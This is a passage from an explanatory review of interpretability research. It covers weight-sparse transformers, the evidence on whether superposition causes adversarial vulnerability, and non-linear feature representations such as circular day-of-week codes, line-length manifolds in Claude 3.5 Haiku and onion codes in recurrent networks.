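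One difficulty is that the weights of a compressed network may not be a sum of the weights it is meant to approximate. Suppose two features, which rarely occur together, each need doubling, but they have to share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. A single weight of 2 doubles both. Adding up separate contributions would give

(+1)(2)(+1) + (−1)(2)(−1) = 4

which is twice as much as the network needs. Olah and colleagues had earlier assumed that such contributions add up, but now think that they often may not. This is also why they doubt that one can recover the ideal weights with compressed sensing, which reconstructs sparse data from a few linear measurements.

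Another approach is to train a model with few connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code at OpenAI. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still perform the task when they held everything else at its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training text.

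One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this mainly with two neurons and two attention channels. One neuron detects a quotation mark and the other records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. These four components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A researcher can inspect all 41, which wouldn't be possible in an ordinary model with thousands of connections per neuron.

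The smaller circuits don't show that all the extra connections in ordinary models are interference. When Gao and colleagues made a model's weights sparser without enlarging the model, its predictions got worse, so many of the removed weights had been useful. A virtual weight is a sum of products of the model's actual weights, and the same actual weights contribute to many virtual ones. Deleting an unwanted connection in an ordinary model therefore also changes wanted ones.

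Weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. They also hadn't scaled past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. To study existing models, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model at every layer. They describe the results as preliminary. An explanation found this way applies to the ordinary model only if the bridges make the two models compute their answers in the same way, and matching outputs alone can't guarantee that.

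## Interference and adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are inputs with very small changes that fool a network. For example, an image classifier may label a photo of a truck as a car after a change too slight for people to notice. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition could help cause such errors. If they are right, networks with more superposition should be easier to fool. Researchers could then test for overlapping features by examining a network's mistakes, without interpreting any learned features.

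### How small changes add up

In the pentagon with five features in two dimensions, feature 1 has overlaps of 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 with the other four. Suppose feature 1 is absent. Raising its two neighbours by 0.1 and lowering the other two by 0.1 changes the reading for feature 1 by

0.1 × (0.31 + 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.31) ≈ 0.22

All four changes raise the reading, because each has the same sign as the corresponding overlap. If the directions were perpendicular, the reading would stay at zero. A bias of −0.31 would remove the false reading if nothing else were active. But if feature 2 is fully active, the false reading of 0.31 it causes cancels the bias, and the extra 0.22 passes through the ReLU.

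The effect grows with the number of features per dimension. With 100 features spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the typical overlap is 0.2. Changing each of the other 99 features by 0.02, up or down to match its overlap, raises the reading for feature 1 by 99 × 0.02 × 0.2, or about 0.40. The combined change has a length of only 0.02 × √99, or about 0.20, so the false reading is twice as large as the change that caused it. More generally, with n evenly spread directions in m dimensions, a change of length λ that leaves a feature itself alone can alter its reading by up to

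λ √(n/m − 1)

This is zero when there are as many dimensions as features.

If the 99 changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically alter the reading by only 0.04. Random noise therefore does much less harm than a change that matches the overlaps, so a network can do well on ordinary data and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. More training data may not help. Elhage and colleagues point out that when features are sparse, overlapping directions are the best solution even for a toy network with unlimited data.

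### Vulnerability in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues tested the prediction on their toy networks, varying feature sparsity to produce different amounts of superposition. They limited adversarial changes to a tenth of the average length of an input vector. Vulnerability to these changes more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the test with 100 features and 20 dimensions and found a correlation of about 0.99 between the two quantities. But making features sparser also changes the inputs, so the correlation alone can't show that superposition is responsible. Gorton and Lewis argue that this difference should hide the link rather than create it, because fewer ReLUs let a change through when fewer features are active. When they looked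 for harmful changes by a different method, however, vulnerability dipped where features had settled into opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the directions seems to matter as well as their number.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a toy classifier instead. Its inputs contain pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. This lets the researchers check that a change has fooled the network without altering the correct answer. The network has to pass the evidence through a narrow layer, and its accuracy on altered inputs depended strongly on how many classes shared each dimension:

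| Classes per dimension | Accuracy with 2 dimensions | Accuracy with 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% (2 classes) | 92.0% (5 classes) |
| 2 | 75.8% (4 classes) | 87.2% (10 classes) |
| 3 | 31.0% (6 classes) | 59.0% (15 classes) |
| 4 | 11.1% (8 classes) | 33.5% (20 classes) |

The number of classes also rises down each column, which could make the task harder for other reasons. Comparing the columns helps to rule this out, since ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2 per cent, while eight classes in two dimensions gave only 11.1 per cent.

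The overlaps also predicted the form of the harmful changes. Stevinson and colleagues used the network's weights to calculate the most damaging change, then compared it with the changes that a standard search found. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about zero for random changes. When the layer had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attempts to fool the network failed. These results show that superposition can be enough to make a network vulnerable, at least when there is almost no other possible cause.

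### Does robust training reduce superposition?

Adversarial training also allows a test of the prediction in reverse. It adds altered inputs to the training data, which makes networks harder to fool. If overlap between features causes the vulnerability, this training should reduce superposition.

Adversarial training reduced superposition in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, but removing it completely took changes whose norm was 80 per cent of the input's, which they found unsatisfying. Gorton and Lewis used changes of 10 per cent and trained for much longer than they thought ordinary training would need. At a given sparsity, their adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In the pair of networks they examined most closely, average interference was about twice as high without adversarial training. But robust networks were often harder to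 fool than their level of superposition would suggest, so the training must have changed something else too.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop the features that are easiest to disturb, which leaves fewer features to store. To test this, he multiplied the strengths of 30 of the 100 features in a toy network by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tested. Without it, the network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

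The result is clear, but the experiment's design made it likely. The changes used in training were a tenth as long as the average input, or about 0.9 even at the highest sparsity, while no weak feature could have a strength above 0.2. A single change could therefore erase or imitate many weak features at once, so keeping those features would be of little use to a network trained on such changes. Elimadi also limited the experiment to the range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently made the network drop more features.

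His explanation also weakens the reverse test as evidence. If a network becomes robust by dropping fragile features, superposition falls as a by-product, so finding less superposition after adversarial training doesn't show that overlap caused the vulnerability.

### Feature counts in vision networks

In trained vision networks, researchers can only estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that had been trained to resist adversarial changes of different sizes. With the same number of learned features active, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. However, robust networks may represent fewer features, which would be easier to rebuild even if all their directions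 were perpendicular.

They also compared ordinary images with adversarial ones. In the last stage of the network, an average of 126 learned features were active on ordinary images, 128 on images altered by a weaker method, and 351 on images altered by a stronger one. We would expect the larger increase if the changes act through many overlapping features. But the autoencoders had been trained on ordinary activations, and unusual activations might turn on more learned features for other reasons.

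Bereska and colleagues tested the reverse prediction more broadly, using their effective number of features, which weights each learned feature by its share of the activation. They applied adversarial training of increasing strength to simple networks and convolutional networks of different sizes, on image sets with 2 to 10 classes. The number of features did not always fall:

| Setting | Effect of adversarial training on the effective number of features |
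|---|---|
| Two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Ten classes | Up to 60 per cent fewer |
| Single-layer networks with 8 units | Fewer, for every number of classes |
| Single-layer networks with 512 units | More, even for ten classes |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Up to 50 per cent fewer |
| ResNet-18, late layers | Up to four times as many |

Bereska and colleagues propose that the effect of adversarial training on the number of features depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. In their account, a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist adversarial changes, while a network without it loses features. This fits the general pattern but not every detail. Moderate adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features while stronger training reduced it below the starting level, and they couldn't explain why.

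These results contradict the claim that robust training always reduces the number of features, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that overlap causes vulnerability. More features are a problem for that second claim mainly in layers that were already full. A layer with 512 neurons and 100 effective features could double its number of features without any of them having to overlap. The results give changes relative to ordinary training, so they don't show whether a layer had more effective features than neurons.

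The two studies also seem to disagree about ResNet-18. One found signs of less superposition in robust versions, and the other found many more features in the late layers. The tasks might explain this, since Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, while Bereska and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has ten and leaves the network more spare capacity. But the studies also measured different things, and neither changed superposition directly in a vision network to see whether robustness changed.

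### A vision network with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues came closer to such an experiment. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output and varied its width. Each class has a vector in this layer, so they could measure the overlaps without a sparse autoencoder. For each successful change, they also measured how well the overlaps predicted its effects on the scores of the classes not directly involved:

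| Dimensions for 10 classes | Average overlap | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

In the narrowest layer, a change that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", much as predicted from the overlaps. The design partly explains this match, because all ten scores depend on the same two numbers. Any change that moves an image from one class to another must therefore change the other scores too.

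The last column matters more for the main prediction. Widening the layer removed most of the overlap but barely improved accuracy on altered images. Relative to accuracy on ordinary images, it fell from 20 to 15 per cent. Stevinson and colleagues cite the low and stable figures as evidence that the vulnerability isn't just due to reduced capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images did improve with width. But the figures also show that overlap between classes in this layer wasn't the main reason these networks were easy to fool. Superposition in earlier layers, or something else, could still be responsible. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

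### Useful patterns that people don't recognise

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues proposed a well-known rival explanation that doesn't involve superposition. They argued that networks rely on patterns that do predict the correct class but that small changes can easily disrupt. For example, a faint texture that people never notice might be more common in photos of cats than of dogs. Adding that texture to a photo of a dog would then mislead the network but not a person.

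Their most striking evidence came from a network trained on altered images with the wrong labels. They labelled each image as the class the change had pushed it towards, so a slightly altered dog might be labelled "cat". The network still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images. This makes sense if the changes contained real information about cats. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain it, because the changes might activate interfering combinations of features that are useful for recognising cats. But this would presumably help a new network only if its features overlapped in similar ways.

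The two explanations can both be true. A network could use fragile patterns and also store them along overlapping directions, and Elimadi combines the explanations in this way. Stevinson and colleagues also present their account as an addition to existing ones. They argue that the same feature could be robust or fragile depending on how its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the network's answer.

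The two explanations differ on what would happen if every feature had its own dimension. The network would no longer be vulnerable if interference were the only cause, as in the toy classifier with one dimension per class, but it would still be vulnerable if fragile patterns were the cause. Suppose a classifier adds up 1,000 weak but real clues, each with its own dimension and a weight of 0.1. Changing every clue by 0.05 in the harmful direction shifts the total by 5, although none of the directions overlap. Small changes can therefore add up through useful weights, so a network's vulnerability is only weak evidence that its features overlap.

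Adversarial examples often fool several independently trained networks, and both explanations can account for this. Networks that learn from similar data could pick up the same fragile patterns. They could also arrange their features in similar ways. In the toy classifier that Stevinson and colleagues studied, strongly correlated inputs led each network to arrange its feature directions in almost the same way, and 98 per cent of the changes that fooled one network also fooled another. With independent inputs, the arrangements varied and only 5 per cent of the changes transferred.

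### What a link would mean for language models

Stevinson and colleagues only conjecture that their mechanism applies to large language models, and Bereska and colleagues leave such models to future work. Moving from images to text isn't straightforward, because one can change every pixel of an image slightly, but text consists of whole tokens, and replacing one can change the activation vector a great deal. Small changes along many overlapping directions would have to come from particular combinations of tokens or from changes made directly to the activations.

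The one-layer language model also complicates the argument about transfer, because its interference weights looked unrelated in two copies trained from different starting points. An input change that exploits those weights in one copy should therefore usually fail in the other. If misleading inputs did transfer between language models, the more likely causes would be fragile patterns in the training text, or overlaps between features that correlations in the text produce in every model.

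Even firm evidence that superposition makes vision networks easier to fool would add only modestly to the case for superposition in language models. It would show that superposition has this effect outside toy networks, but language models could be vulnerable to adversarial examples whether or not their features overlap.

A stronger test would use the overlaps between feature directions measured inside a language model to predict which combinations of unrelated features cause a particular false reading, and how large that reading is. Researchers could then compare the predictions with the model's behaviour and check whether the effect shrinks in wider models that represent the same features. If the predictions held, they would be good evidence of interference between those features. They still wouldn't show that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, because two directions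 can overlap even when the space has enough dimensions to keep them orthogonal.

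## Representations that are not single directions

Nearly all the experiments so far looked for directions. A sparse autoencoder returns directions whatever form the network's features take. A linear probe, which predicts a property from a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, also tests a single direction. If a network stored some features in another form, these methods could miss them or split each one into several directions.

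### Many features or all of them

Lewis Smith, who works on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, thinks there is good evidence for the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that many features are directions. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, he considers the strong version, that all or nearly all features are directions, much more speculative.

Finding more directions does little to support the strong version, that every feature is a direction. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's features are directions and the rest have some other form. A sparse autoencoder would still return only directions, and many of them would be real and interpretable. Its dictionary could look much the same if the share were 100 per cent, so the likelihood ratio it provides between the two cases is close to 1. Evidence for the strong version has to come from measuring what the directions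 leave unexplained.

The distinction also affects estimates of how many features are missing. Olah, writing for Anthropic in July 2024, pointed out that Claude has knowledge of small coffee shops and street intersections in San Francisco, while the largest dictionary had features only for some of the city's neighbourhoods. He took this to suggest that Claude has at least a hundred times as many features. Smith objects that this follows only if a model needs a direction for each piece of its knowledge. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, may rate one move above another because a long search through later positions favours it, without storing the reason anywhere.

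### Days of the week in a circle

The best-known challenge to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months.

A circle needs two dimensions, but so do any two ordinary features, so a further test is needed to tell whether a feature is itself two-dimensional. A feature is called reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be, or that never occur together, as with breeds of dog. A circle can't be split in either way. On a unit circle, if the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one has to be 0, so the two aren't independent, and rotating the axes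 doesn't make them independent. A circle also has no large group of points on a line that could be separated from the rest, because a line crosses a circle at no more than two points.

Real activations are too noisy for a strict test, so Engels and colleagues measured two quantities. One is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates under any rotation, which is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The other is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the first was 0.95 bits and the second was 48 per cent. The second would be 29 per cent for seven equally common points spaced evenly on a perfect circle, so the real cluster is less regular than that.

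To search for such features, they grouped the directions in existing dictionaries by similarity and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. They ranked 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on a combination of the two measures. The days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the 20th century 15th and the months 28th. They couldn't interpret most of the other high-ranking groups and don't know whether this is because few such features exist or because the method misses them.

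### Moving a model around the circle

A circle in the activations could be a by-product that the model never uses. GPT-2 has the circles but solved only 8 of 49 problems like "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar problems about months. Mistral 7B solved 31 of the day problems and 125 of the month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143, so Engels and colleagues ran their interventions on these two models.

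They trained a linear probe to map the activations for each day to the point

(cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7)

where α numbers the days. They then moved the activation to the point for a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the problems. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation vector for that token. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

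These experiments show that the plane carries the information the model uses, but not that it holds one two-dimensional feature, because changing two one-dimensional features together would have the same effect. The case for a single feature depends on the statistical test and on whether points between the days mean anything. Olah had named this kind of continuity as a reason to treat something as a single multidimensional feature. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" does lie closer to Tuesday than "Monday" does, and "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday.

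### Addition and scaling can survive

The circle is less of a problem for linearity than it first appears. If u and v are perpendicular directions, a day at angle θ with strength r contributes

r (cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

to the activation vector. Other features can add their own vectors to this one, and doubling r doubles its length without changing the day. So addition and scaling can both hold, and only the claim that each feature has a single direction fails. Engels and colleagues accept this. They had called the first version of their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), and added "one-dimensionally" to the title after a discussion among researchers about what "linear" should mean.

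Scaling still restricts the possible shapes. Olah describes each point on the circle as the end of a ray, so the whole circle shrinks to zero as the feature weakens. The GPT-2 clusters seem to fit this description, because their main direction of variation is a kind of intensity that changes the circle's radius, and their overall shape is closer to a cone than a circle.

The Othello network, an earlier apparent counterexample, stores the board along directions, which Nanda and colleagues found by looking for "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. Let c be +1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A piece belongs to the player to move if c × t = 1. If the network stores c × t along a direction, the reading equals c on black's turns and −c on white's. Over a whole game, the readings for each colour average out, so a linear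 probe for colour fails even though the representation is linear.

Researchers can mistake a linear representation for a nonlinear one by testing the wrong property. This possibility makes the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis hard to refute, because a defender can answer any failed probe by saying that researchers haven't found the right property yet. The test by Engels and colleagues partly avoids this problem because it starts from the shape of the activations and considers every rotation.

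### A running count of characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines. In text wrapped to a fixed width, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare that count with the width of earlier lines and work out whether the next word fits. It receives text only as tokens, without their character lengths.

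The average activation vectors for character counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. A linear probe applied after the second layer could still predict the count with an R² of 0.985, because a weighted sum can rise steadily along a curve, just as height rises along a spiral staircase. The probe's accuracy is therefore not strong evidence that a single direction represents the count.

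The curve affects whether the model breaks a line. In one prompt, the line was 42 characters long and the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average vector for 42 with the average for other counts. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Removing that part of the activations had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break.

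Storing the count as a length along one direction would be simpler but would have two disadvantages. With equal steps, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and the model's normalisation makes such differences in length hard to use. The count would also be hard to compare with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by their inner product, which in one dimension is the product of two numbers. This product grows with either number and has no peak where they nearly match. If the count and the line width lie on curves instead, the head can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The inner product is then greatest when the line is almost full, and Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this.

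### Covering a curve with directions

The dictionary of 10 million features learned for Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the curve with ten of them. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between their centres. Together, the ten features closely reconstruct the average vectors for all 150 character counts, apart from slight kinks.

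Training can favour even finer coverage. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) demonstrates this on a circle with dictionaries of 4, 8 and 24 directions (a manifold here is a smooth curve or surface). Suppose a dictionary has evenly spaced directions and rebuilds each point on a circle of radius 1 exactly from the two nearest ones. The average total activation strength, and so the L1 penalty, is then

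| Directions on the circle | Average total activation strength |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

A real encoder can only approximate this, but each additional direction still lowers the penalty a little, even though the network has only one circle. The gains soon become tiny, so a dictionary that keeps adding directions to common curves may do so instead of learning rarer features.

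This gives feature splitting another possible cause. The 33 features in the earlier example form only 528 pairs, whereas a curve can be divided indefinitely. Engels and colleagues expected a circle to produce a cluster of similar directions, so they searched for such clusters. The character count is more reassuring because the same family of features appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, although some of the features split according to line width.

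When learned features lie along curves, whether a layer needs superposition depends on how many dimensions the curves occupy. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition for curves as occurring when the dimensions of all their subspaces add up to more than the layer has. The one-layer model has 3,636 learned features and 512 dimensions. If all the features covered curves in the same ratio as the character count, with ten features for six dimensions, the curves would need about 2,180 dimensions, so the layer would need superposition. If they covered circles with 24 features each, the circles would need only 303 dimensions and would fit without it. The second case is extreme, since features such as Arabic script don't look like points on a circle, but the number of learned features alone can't rule it out.

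### Position stored as length

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a code that, unlike circles and curves, does not leave scaling intact. The researchers trained gated recurrent networks, which read tokens one at a time and keep a running memory in a single vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. With 30 possible tokens, there were 270 combinations of token and position.

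The smallest networks give each token one direction and record its position by the length of the vector. In a simplified version, the first token has length 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The sequence "a, b, a" then becomes

1.01 a + 0.1 b

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest contribution, receives that token back as input, subtracts its contribution and continues with the next. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network must remove each token's contribution before it can read the next, like peeling the layers of an onion.

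They tested three accounts by changing one or more stored tokens and checking whether the network then produced the intended sequence:

| Units in the network | Separate subspace for each position | Separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | Position stored as length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
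| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The large networks had room for a linear code and used one. The length-based intervention also worked on them, probably because it can imitate the way they store tokens, so its success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. The failure of both linear interventions in the smallest networks is better evidence for the onion. Probes designed to read the whole sequence at once also failed, including nonlinear ones.

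In the onion code, strength encodes position rather than intensity or confidence, so making a vector ten times shorter changes its meaning from "a comes first" to "a comes second". One could still describe the code as linear by defining one feature per token, with a strength of 1.01 for "a" in this example. The vector would then be a weighted sum of 30 directions, but each strength would encode a list of positions. The linear representation hypothesis therefore rules out little unless it also limits what a strength can mean.

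The onion representation is a clear counterexample to the claim that neural networks in general use only linear codes. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the task suits the onion by requiring the tokens strictly in order, and because transformers can look back at earlier tokens instead of packing them into one vector. Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, but they suggest that large models may face similar pressure because these models have to fit many features into a relatively small residual stream.

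### Directions that change during a conversation

A direction is also less useful if its meaning depends on the context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that statements a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The change affects information relevant to the conversation, while the representation of generic information mostly stays the same. The change is generally consistent across many layers.

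This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a fixed direction as a lie detector, but it doesn't show that addition or scaling fails. The direction might represent something like "true according to this conversation", which would change as the conversation does, much as "mine" and "theirs" change with each move in Othello. To distinguish this from a direction that has lost its meaning, researchers would need a description that predicts the readings both before and after the change.

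### Alternatives to a sum of directions

Bhalla and colleagues keep the sum but replace the directions. In their model, each active feature contributes a point on its own manifold:

x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to the ordinary linear representation hypothesis. The paper doesn't claim that real networks fit the model exactly, and it describes the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope. It found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B, and moving activations between known points changed the network's outputs smoothly.

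They distinguish two ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. A few directions can span its subspace and all be active at every point, or many directions can each cover a small region. In practice, they found an inefficient mixture of the two. This could help explain why dictionaries differ between training runs. If the manifold is a circle, for example, a second dictionary could cover it equally well with its directions turned by a few degrees. It could also explain why steering with one learned feature often works badly, because pushing along a single direction moves the activation off the manifold.

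Features with similar directions may belong to different manifolds, so Bhalla and colleagues group learned features by when they fire. Features that cover different parts of a curve rarely fire together, but features that jointly span it usually do. On artificial data, the groups matched the known manifolds. Counting groups instead of learned features would better estimate what a layer contains, although features with mixed roles make the method unreliable. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) keep the ordinary sparse sum for their proofs and note that it can still capture the local structure of more complicated features.

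Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, questions whether features combine only by addition. "Surprise" has different implications next to "birthday" and next to "diagnosis", so he adds terms that depend on the product of two activation strengths. He trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second component to predict the autoencoder's errors from its activation strengths. This reduced the error by 23 per cent, but 95.5 per cent of the correction came from linear terms and only 4.5 per cent from products.

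The products mattered more when he trained everything together. The products alone reduced the distortion of the model's predictions by 8.6 per cent, and the linear and product terms combined reduced it by 51.9 per cent. These results come from one layer of one model. They also don't show that the network itself uses products, because a separate learned feature for "surprise diagnosis" might have the same effect as the product, as "die in German" does in the one-layer model.

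### The four observations if many features were curves

If many of the network's features were curves, a dictionary would still contain many interpretable features, because a feature for "about 45 characters into the line" is as easy to understand as one for "Arabic script". The count might even be higher, but it would be weaker evidence that the network has more features than dimensions.

Activation strength would also look much the same to a rater. A learned feature for 45 characters is most active at 45 and less active at 40 or 50, so its strongest activations fit the description best. But the strength measures closeness to a point on the curve, not intensity or confidence. Gurnee and colleagues read the model's confidence from the length of the vector in the whole six-dimensional subspace. Plotting strength against the property would show the difference, because the strength would rise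 and then fall instead of rising steadily.

The logit weights would also look sensible to a rater. If the output vectors for the seven days lay on the same circle as the features, a learned feature for Tuesday would have its largest logit weight on "Tuesday". The weights on "Monday" and "Wednesday" would be 62 per cent as large, and those on the days furthest away would be negative.

Only the interference weights would look partly different. Curves in overlapping subspaces would still produce many small, apparently random weights between unrelated features, but the unwanted weights within one curve should follow a pattern. Gurnee and colleagues found that the vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and those for even more distant counts are slightly similar again. They call this ringing and show that it arises when a curve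 has to fit into few dimensions. They interpret it as a kind of interference weight when the counts are treated as separate features. Unlike the apparently random weights in the one-layer model, this pattern should reappear in a second copy trained from a different starting point.
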